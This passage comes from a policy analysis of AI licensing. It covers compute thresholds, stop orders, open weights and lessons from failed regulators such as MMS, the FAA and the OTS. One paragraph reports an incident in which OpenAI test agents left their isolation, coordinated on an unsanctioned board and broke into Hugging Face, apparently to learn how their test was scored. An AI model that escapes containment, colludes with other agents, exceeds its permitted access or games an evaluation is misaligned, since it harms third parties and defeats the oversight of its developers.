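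ControlAI would also ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems, even if the models are below the thresholds. The first ban would need an agreed measure of general intelligence. The second would prohibit work that, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, frontier developers were already eagerly pursuing in 2025. Congress could ban that work, but an agency shouldn't make that decision while reviewing an application.

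### When a power to stop is enough

A power to stop avoids most of these drawbacks because it leaves companies alone until officials find a specific danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An order could cover only some users or purposes, so officials could block a model's help with laboratory work while leaving the rest of it running. Narrower orders matter because shutting down a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on would itself cause serious harm, and officials might hesitate to do it.

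The Secretary could act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for fixing weaknesses earlier. Fathom isn't a neutral observer, because it helped develop the auditing model that the bill uses, but its criticism is reasonable. If an audit found that Pellworth's safeguards were inadequate but no catastrophic risk was imminent, officials couldn't use the emergency power.

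A stop order also works only if someone can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, Ted Lieu's House bill, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules, Broadband Breakfast reports.

### Market concentration

Licensing could protect the largest companies from competition. A company with several models on sale keeps earning money while officials review its next one, but a newcomer with a single model earns nothing until its review ends. Smith warned that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. Some contributors to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper says that contributors didn't necessarily endorse all of it.

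Concentration is also a safety problem. If most of the economy relies on a few models, one successful attack could make many other systems fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this risk for any widely used model.

Supporters of licensing can reply that frontier development is already concentrated in a few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American ones in 2025, and a rule that covers only those companies doesn't burden an ordinary startup. This reply holds for a license with a high threshold but not for ControlAI's application license.

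A deadline for reviews would also help newcomers. The American AI Security Act, a pending bill that provides for reviews by the National Security Agency, would let a company release its model if the government didn't finish in time. But an overloaded agency would then let through models it hadn't finished reviewing.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it, as Meta did with its Llama models. After that, a stop order can do very little. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, related companies, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone could keep using them. A register wouldn't help either, because nobody would have a complete list of the copies.

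The case for a license is therefore strongest for open release, since officials get only one chance to prevent the harm. But a license could also hurt competition most there, because small companies and researchers use open models to avoid depending on the largest developers.

Foreign models also limit what a power to stop can achieve. By mid-2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had replicated the approach behind OpenAI's o1, a model that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. If American officials stopped Pellworth from publishing a model while an equally capable Chinese one was free to download, Americans would lose a domestic model with almost no gain in safety.

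A narrower license could answer much of this. Officials would check whether the new weights add serious danger beyond that of models people can already download, and approve the release quickly if they don't. If Pellworth's model were far more capable than every open model, officials could require the company to run it only on its own servers for several months first. Pellworth could then watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

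Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification. If it does, the developer would have to publish a new report no later than the release, but wouldn't need anyone's permission to release the weights.

### Which models and companies to cover

All of these instruments need a *trigger*, a test for deciding who has to comply. Most proposals use training compute, the developer's size, or both.

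| Law or proposal | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | In force; starts January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| Utah HB 286 | Failed in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | At least $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties |
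| FRONTIER Act | Pending | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | Over $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Proposal | None | Over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
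| ControlAI training license | Proposal | More than 10^25 operations | None |

A threshold of 10^26 training operations has become the American default. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that even the Utah bill used it. The number has no special scientific meaning. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that when California considered it in 2024, no research had found that models above that threshold were particularly likely to be dangerous. Supporters chose it to roughly cover the generation after GPT-4.

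Compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. A law could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

*Post-training*, the further training that follows a model's initial run, makes compute harder to count. Suppose Pellworth uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the initial run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act counts both stages, so Pellworth couldn't avoid the Act by moving work into post-training. But the definition has no rule for computation used to generate training data or for failed runs. Training compute also excludes the extra computation a model uses to work through each question,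 which can improve its answers considerably.

*Distillation*, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is a bigger problem. If Pellworth spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then 2 × 10^25 on a small one that learns from its answers, the small model may inherit many of the large one's abilities yet fall well below the American line. It is above the European line, but a slightly smaller model could fall below that too. OpenAI's small models show how poorly compute can track capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, and they thought it unlikely that OpenAI's "mini" models had used more than 10^26 operations.

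Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by regulating the company. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover both of Pellworth's models if the company spent enough. Officials could also look at dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection of a secret training method or employees who might sabotage safety systems. Company spending is also easier for non-experts to follow than changes in training methods.

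But if another company paid for access to Pellworth's large model and distilled it for $20 million, neither the 10^26-operation threshold nor the $1 billion spending threshold would bring that company under the rules. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem after an emergency, because its stop orders would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the stopped model's outputs. The orders wouldn't bind an outside company acting alone, however, and they wouldn't automatically cover a copy made before the order.

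The FRONTIER Act applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet all of its tests for compute, revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a frontier model, used it only internally and earned almost nothing wouldn't have to register, publish a safety plan or undergo a yearly audit. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could stop its work. A better rule would apply the heavier duties to any developer that spends enough, whatever its revenue.

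The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. Its revenue test is based on what an operator earned from a system in the previous year, so on a literal reading it could miss a new system during its first months on sale.

Thresholds also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. Raising them makes sense as computing gets cheaper, because otherwise the law would gradually cover ordinary companies. The ban on lowering them reassures small developers that officials can't extend the rules to them without a vote in Congress.

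But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which often justify a lower threshold. If a new method produced the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute, the threshold would need to fall to 10^25 to keep covering it. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it, which could take years. Congress could avoid that delay by letting the agency lower the compute threshold, while keeping a spending minimum to protect small companies. Trahan's revised version could still change these provisions.

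### When the duty should begin

Smith divides AI development into setting up the hardware, training the model and releasing it, and a license could apply at each stage. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Release is the easiest stage to regulate because officials have a finished model to examine. But a review at that point comes too late if someone stole the model during training.

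The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 exposed another weakness. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

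The break-in involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a license for public release would have made no difference, and neither would the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing.

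The FRONTIER Act would have done somewhat better. It requires a report within 72 hours once a developer has good reason to believe it has lost control of a model, with no general exception for tests. The emergency power also covers internal use, though the Secretary would have had to show an imminent risk on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even so, the government would probably have been too late. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20.

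Different duties should therefore begin at different times. A company can notify the agency when it plans a large training run, which takes little effort and gives officials time to prepare. Safety rules for testing should apply before the company lets a new model act as an agent, even inside its own laboratory. A full review can wait until shortly before release, and matters most when the company wants to publish the weights.

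Rules for testing would have had the best chance of preventing the Hugging Face break-in. They could require a developer to cut off outside networks and have someone watching who can end the test immediately. Without such rules, a licensing system could make these accidents more likely, because developers would have to run more tests of dangerous abilities to get their licenses. But enforcing the rules would mean letting inspectors or auditors into a laboratory long before the company has anything to sell.

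## How licensing bodies have failed in other sectors

An agency can have all the powers described so far and still fail to use them. In four of the five failures below, investigators found that officials had some warning of the danger, and in the fifth, officials lacked information they could have demanded. In two further cases, the agency was too cautious and kept useful things from the public.

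### Deepwater Horizon and the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and decided whether they could drill there. A company needed an approved exploration plan and a drilling permit, and had to accept inspections. But the MMS mostly regulated the company operating the lease, even though contractors did much of the dangerous work. Its rules didn't require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is sealed. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig ran one anyway on April 20, 2010, and misread the result.

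The MMS had known for years that its rules were out of date. Under several administrations, it tried to make companies adopt a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that industry opposition had delayed this requirement until September 2010, five months after the accident. The MMS also dropped a plan to collect more data on accidents after the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses, which might have shown that a serious accident was becoming more likely.

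The commission put much of the blame on the agency's conflicting jobs. The MMS collected the government's income from offshore leases, and the law required it to develop offshore oil quickly as well as safely. Politicians wanted the revenue and companies wanted faster permits, so the agency often gave safety a lower priority.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, had too few staff. An internal review, the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with five for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. Requests to modify permits in the New Orleans district rose by 71% in four years, and the number of engineers didn't keep pace. Some companies called one district office after another until they found an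 engineer who would approve their requests, which staff called "engineer shopping."

Inspectors had little training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. One inspector arrived at a platform and found that the operator had flown in the inspector's own brother to deal with him. Another issued several citations on his first day, and the company had complained about his rudeness before he got back to the office.

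The fines were small relative to operating costs. The maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility. In 2009 inspectors issued 2,298 citations and referred 87 of them for fines. The agency collected $919,000 that year, or about $400 per citation. Inspectors also issued 121 orders to shut down a facility, which hurt companies much more than fines did.

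The explosion killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The commission put the economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished the MMS within two months. He gave leasing to one new bureau, safety to another and revenue collection to a separate office. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called this a significant improvement but thought the safety staff were still too exposed to pressure for more production. It wanted an independent safety agency inside the department.

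Separating safety from revenue removed a conflict of interest but didn't solve the staffing problem, and the safety bureau still needed money and expertise. Michael Bromwich, who led the reorganization, told Congress that the number of inspectors was "nowhere near where we need to be," according to the American Geosciences Institute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Oil and Gas Management* that key challenges remained after the split. In 2016 it concluded that the safety bureau's later restructuring hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

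A better regulator might not have prevented the blowout, because BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean made the immediate mistakes. Bromwich denied that the disaster was a failure of government. But an agency with more engineers and a rule on pressure tests would at least have had a chance to catch those mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Federal Aviation Administration

Before airlines can carry passengers on a new type of plane, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that its design meets safety rules. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a plane first certified in 1967, so Boeing didn't need an entirely new certificate. The FAA amended the old one in March 2017, after a review that focused on the changes. It had authorized some Boeing employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

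One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, although the plane had two. According to Good Morning America, congressional investigators found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training.

The FAA therefore knew too little when it certified the plane. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The congressional investigation found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.

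The FAA knew much more after October 29, 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia and the plane crashed into the sea. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to such a malfunction, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

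The House transportation committee's majority staff blamed regulatory capture in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA depended on the company for their pay and promotion. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. But Congress shared responsibility, since it had for years encouraged delegating such checks to manufacturers and passed a law expanding the practice less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash.

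Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw this as an even worse sign, because it meant a plane could meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

On March 10, 2019, the same malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the recovery effort in Indonesia. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, later than most other regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

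In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on the agency's behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. The FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, then began sharing that job with Boeing again in 2025.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers hadn't reinstalled four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, criticized both Boeing's factory and the FAA's inspections of it. The accident shows that a regulator that fixes its review of product designs still has to check the company's day-to-day work separately. Because the failure was in manufacturing, it isn't evidence that the new rules for approving designs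 don't work.

### Fukushima and Japan's nuclear regulator

A company needed a permit to build a nuclear reactor in Japan, and officials checked the reactor's design against the hazards known at the time. When the Fukushima Daiichi plant got its first permit in the 1960s, its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, planned for a tsunami of 3.1 meters. The law didn't require existing reactors to meet any stricter standards that officials adopted later.

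An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament found in 2012 that the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the ground level of the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its electricity. Without electricity, the reactors would lose their cooling. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 meters was possible, but the company didn't tell the regulator until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

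By the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator had spent years waiting for TEPCO, the plant's operator, to finish a safety review. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials often rotated through other parts of the ministry, so few became experts. The parliamentary commission that investigated the accident called it "profoundly manmade." It also found that regulators and companies feared tougher rules would help opponents win lawsuits, since a new requirement could look like an admission that existing plants weren't safe.

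The tsunami arrived on March 11, four days after TEPCO shared its estimate. Three reactors melted down and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the stress and disrupted medical care that followed the disaster, though the nuclear accident did not cause all of them. The government has put the cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the plant at more than 23 trillion yen, or roughly $150 billion.

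Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the industry ministry. The authority can require old reactors to meet new standards, and every reactor had to pass a fresh review before restarting.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has used its power to refuse operators. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating a large plant because of security failures, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. However, a 2023 law gave the industry ministry the decision on how long reactors can operate, despite the objection of one of the authority's five commissioners. The authority is clearly stronger than the regulator it replaced, but it could lose some of that strength even if it stays formally independent.

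The case is another reason not to give an AI model permanent approval. It is also relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which would put its new office in the Commerce Department, an agency that exists largely to promote American business.

### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Washington Mutual, a Seattle bank, held a federal savings charter, a license that required it to operate safely and accept regular examinations. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) could order changes to its lending, fine it or remove its executives. The bank specialized in mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. By the end of 2007, these made up almost half of the home loans on its books.

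OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, according to a Senate investigation published in 2011. They found weak checks on borrowers' incomes and repeated failures to fix earlier problems. Yet the OTS took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending during those years and kept rating the bank as fundamentally sound until February 2008.

Part of the explanation may be that banks funded the OTS through fees. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, and the OTS director called the bank's chief executive his "largest constituent" in an email. A bank could also change regulators by changing its charter. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved to the OTS from another federal regulator in 2007. Nobody can show that the fees changed a particular decision, but each strict decision risked driving away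 a bank and its fees.

The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation gave a simpler reason in 2010. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) trusted the bank's management for too long because the bank was profitable and kept promising to improve.

In September 2008, customers withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual in ten days, and regulators closed the bank. With $307 billion in assets, it was the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion, so depositors and the insurance fund lost nothing, but shareholders and many bondholders lost heavily.

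Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010 and divided its work among other regulators. This ended one way of shopping for a lenient supervisor, although banks can still choose between state and federal charters.

Supervisors again failed to act forcefully enough before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank and hadn't pushed it hard enough to fix them. The Fed doesn't depend on fees from the banks it supervises, so changing how an agency is funded won't necessarily make it act. New York's AI office will collect fees from large developers, but those developers can't escape its rules by choosing another regulator. The FRONTIER Act's private auditors are more like the OTS because a developer could switch auditors.

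### Dangerous pathogens and the Federal Select Agent Program

American laboratories have to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they can keep pathogens such as anthrax and Ebola. They must also follow safety rules, accept inspections and get FBI security clearance for their staff. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the program together. Officials can refuse or revoke a registration, so it works much like a license.

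The program knew which laboratories held pathogens but not how often their safety procedures failed. Laboratories often kill a pathogen so that other researchers can study it safely. The program knew of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which some of the pathogen had survived. The GAO found 11 more, and said in 2016 that the true total was unknown because the program didn't ask laboratories to identify such cases on its reporting forms.

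In a 2017 report, the GAO explained why inspectors might miss serious problems. The CDC and the Agriculture Department own some of the laboratories that the program oversees, so inspectors might have to inspect their own employer's laboratories. The agencies had reduced this conflict of interest by leading inspections of each other's laboratories, but they hadn't formally assessed the remaining risks or identified which laboratory activities were most dangerous. Laboratory staff and other experts told the GAO that inspectors spent a lot of time on inventories and paperwork.

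The best-known failure was at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Everyone involved thought the samples were dead. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

In 2017 the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods for killing pathogens work. The Government Accountability Office recommended that the two agencies running the program, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, develop a joint workforce plan and base inspections on risk. It's hard to tell whether these changes have made laboratories safer, because better reporting can raise the number of known incidents even when the real number is falling.

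Officials in this case had the addresses and inventories but lacked the crucial fact. An AI register could have the same gap if it required developers to submit their safety plans but not to report how often their safeguards had failed.

### COVID-19 tests and the Food and Drug Administration

Hospital and university laboratories in the United States had long designed many of their own tests without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission. Once the government declared an emergency over COVID-19 in early 2020, the FDA expected them to get an *emergency use authorization* first. This procedure was meant to speed up access to medical products, but it added a step for laboratories that already knew how to make a test.

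The FDA authorized the CDC's COVID-19 test, the country's main test, on February 4, 2020. Within days, state laboratories reported that the kits weren't working. The FDA knew the test had failed, but it waited until February 29 to let qualified laboratories use their own tests without first getting authorization. Officials had good reason to worry about inaccurate tests, because a false negative could send an infected person back to work. People would blame the agency for allowing such a test, but they were less likely to blame it for an infection that nobody had detected.

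The United States had tested a few thousand people at most by the end of February, while South Korea, which had also authorized its first commercial test on February 4, had tested close to 100,000. The CDC's faulty kits and strict limits on who could be tested caused some of the difference. There is no reliable estimate of how many people died because of the FDA's share of the delay.

In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without any authorization. Many of the tests performed poorly, and the FDA reversed the policy in May. Two senior FDA officials later wrote that the policy had been a mistake. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2022 that the agency had often accepted a higher risk of poor tests to make more tests available.

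The US has gone back and forth on who should review laboratories' own tests. The FDA adopted a rule in 2024 to bring them under its regular oversight, and a federal court struck it down the next year. It would have been easier to decide before the pandemic which laboratories could start testing without approval, and officials then wouldn't have lost most of February.

### The cost of licensing a reactor

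American nuclear regulation began with the same conflict of interest as Japan's. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s and gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company now needs the NRC's permission to build and operate a reactor, and it pays for the review by the hour, so its bill grows as long as reviewers keep asking questions.

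At the end of 2016, NuScale, a company that designs small nuclear reactors, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval of its first design. It says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing the application. NRC staff finished their technical review in 2020, and the final rule approving the design took effect in 2023, but NuScale still didn't have permission to build a reactor at any particular site.

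The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew that its process was expensive. But its staff would face an inquiry if a reactor they approved melted down, and nobody would investigate them if a safe one was never built. If a coal plant runs in place of the unbuilt reactor, its air pollution kills people, but those deaths are hard to attribute to any one official's decision.

American reactors cost so much mainly for reasons other than licensing. The two newest reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant got their licenses about four years after the company applied. Construction then took more than a decade, and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Problems with design, parts supply and site management caused much of the overrun, though safety rules also made the work slower and more expensive.

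In 2024 Congress cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly fees for applicants with advanced designs and told the agency to work more efficiently. A 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The agency has since sped up some reviews. How well it can meet the new deadlines depends on its staff, and reactors approved under them will have to run for years before anyone can judge whether the agency missed something.

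### Why the refusal of thalidomide matters

The same incentives that made the FDA slow in 2020 helped prevent a disaster 60 years earlier. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell asked to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law at the time let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application at the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was thin. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, restarting the review period each time, while the company complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a report that the drug might damage nerves, and asked whether it could also harm a fetus. She didn't yet know that it caused severe birth defects, which doctors in Germany and Australia discovered late in 1961. The company withdrew its application the following March.

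Thalidomide injured at least 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA later counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken samples that the company seeking approval gave to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had kept the drug from going on sale, but she couldn't stop the company from distributing it before approval. A license for the release of AI models would have the same weakness if a developer could give an unapproved model to thousands of people by calling them testers.

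In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that far fewer new drugs reached the market each year after the law passed, although the decline had begun earlier. Patients got better evidence about their medicines but sometimes waited longer for useful ones.

Kelsey's experience is relevant to the American AI Security Act, under which a company could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline. She could prevent approval by default only because the law let her reject an incomplete application and her superiors supported her. A reviewer of AI models who couldn't restart the review period would need to find firm evidence of danger before the deadline.

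### What the inquiries can't measure

Thalidomide is unusual because people in other countries took the drug, so people could see what the FDA had prevented. Normally nobody can count the crashes or explosions that licensing has prevented. Governments open inquiries after disasters, so a collection of official reports will make licensing look worse than it is.

Hindsight also makes it hard to tell which warning signs predict failure. Examiners found 500 deficiencies at Washington Mutual, which failed, but they also find many faults at banks that survive. Testing whether a long list of unresolved findings predicts failure would require comparing banks that failed with banks that didn't. The same kind of comparison would be needed for a shortage of inspectors or a regulator inside an industry ministry.

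From 2004 to 2009, American offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, according to Weaver, who cites the national commission on the oil spill. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely reason. This comparison is better evidence than a single accident because it covers several years and many companies. But countries also differ in their weather, equipment and workforce, and the United States reported fewer injuries than its peers, which suggests that its records were incomplete.

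The warning signs in the table are therefore reasons to look more closely at an agency, but they can't prove by themselves that it is failing.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| The agency also promotes the industry or earns money from it | MMS, Japan's nuclear regulator | Officials drop or delay safety rules after companies object |
| The company's employees do the agency's checking | FAA | Bad test results stay inside the company; managers overrule the agency's experts |
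| The agency depends on fees from companies that can leave | OTS | Companies switch regulators; problems pile up without penalties |
| The agency oversees its own facilities | Federal Select Agent Program | Inspectors and the people they inspect have the same employer |
| There are too few qualified staff | MMS | Applications grow faster than the workforce; inspectors ask companies to explain the equipment |
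| Old approvals escape new standards | Japan's nuclear regulator, FAA | New evidence of danger doesn't lead to a fresh review |
| Officials don't collect the right information | MMS, Federal Select Agent Program | Forms don't ask about near misses; outsiders find incidents that the agency missed |
| Penalties are too small | MMS | Paying a fine costs less than stopping work |
| Officials get blamed for bad approvals but not for delays | FDA in 2020, NRC | Reviewers keep asking for more data; nobody estimates the cost of waiting |

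## Setting up the body: legal form, leadership, money and staff

Lawmakers decide an agency's staffing and its place in government when they create it, often in a few clauses that attract little attention. The American offshore drilling regulator had too few engineers, and Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. An AI body could be an independent commission, an office in a ministry, a unit of an existing regulator, or part of an organization above the national level.

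| Home | Example | Who can dismiss its leaders | Who sets the budget | Other missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The president, for any reason since June 2026 | Congress | Competition and consumer protection; a new AI commission could have none |
| Office in a ministry | FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary (pending) | The Secretary of Commerce | Congress, though the bill provides no money | The department promotes American business |
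| Unit in an existing regulator | New York's AI office | The governor can dismiss the superintendent who runs the department | The legislature; large developers pay the cost | The department supervises banks and insurers |
| Above national level | EU AI Office | The European Commission | The European Parliament and member governments | The office also promotes AI research and use |

### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

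A commission is a small group, usually of five, that decides by vote. Its members serve long terms that end in different years, so the seats don't all open at once for a new president to fill. For about 90 years, Congress could also bar the president from firing a commissioner without a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, telling them only that their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The Court ruled 6–3 that he could. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The decision overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners because the Court considered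 their work mostly legislative and judicial.

An AI licensing commission would almost certainly fall under the new rule. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the Court treated three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases internally and suing in federal court. A body that licenses models or orders developers to fix problems would use much the same powers. Congress could still give commissioners seven-year terms, but a president could remove any of them early.

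Some protection may survive for other bodies. The Court said that a body with no executive power need not follow the rule. It left open whether the rule applies to the Federal Reserve and to specialized tribunals outside the regular federal courts. In *Trump v. Cook*, a 5–4 decision from the same day, it let the Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continues, as Ballotpedia reports. But the possible exception for the Fed rests on its resemblance to the country's first two national banks, and an AI regulator could hardly claim a similar history.

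The firings also show how a president can get around a rule on party balance. They left the FTC with two members, both Republicans, and nothing forced the president to fill the empty seats. Congress could respond by requiring three votes to approve a license. A president who left the commission with fewer than three members would then block new approvals, which would give developers a reason to object. Emergency orders should need only one member's approval, because under a three-vote rule a depleted commission couldn't stop a harmful model.

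A commission still has advantages over a single official. The Senate can refuse to confirm a replacement, and a commissioner who loses a vote can publish a dissent to alert Congress and the press. These safeguards are weaker than job security, and a commission decides more slowly than a single official. The ruling doesn't bind the states, so a state could protect its own AI commissioners if its constitution allows.

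### Boards that advise and private regulators

Congress could instead separate the technical judgment from the legal decision. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a pending U.S. Senate bill from Senator Mark Warner, would create an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The board would develop a process for testing which abilities make a model a serious risk and recommend good practices, but it couldn't approve or block a model.

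The heads of NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work with AI developers. Members would serve terms of up to three years, could be reappointed once, and would elect their own chair. The bill requires the removal of anyone who breaks the conflict-of-interest policy or can't get a security clearance. It doesn't specify whether the officials who chose a member could dismiss that member for other reasons.

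After the first appointments, the board would largely control its own membership. When a member left early, the chair would nominate a successor from the same group if possible, and the other members would vote. This would make it harder for an administration to pack the board, but would also give the experts who come from developers a vote on who joins the board.

Members of a board like this have a better legal claim to protection from being fired than members of a licensing commission, because the board mainly studies and recommends. The claim is still uncertain, since Justice Sonia Sotomayor's list of agencies whose protection is now in doubt includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and doesn't issue fines. Advisers have little influence if officials can quietly ignore them. A law could require the official who licenses models to publish the board's advice and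 explain any decision to reject it.

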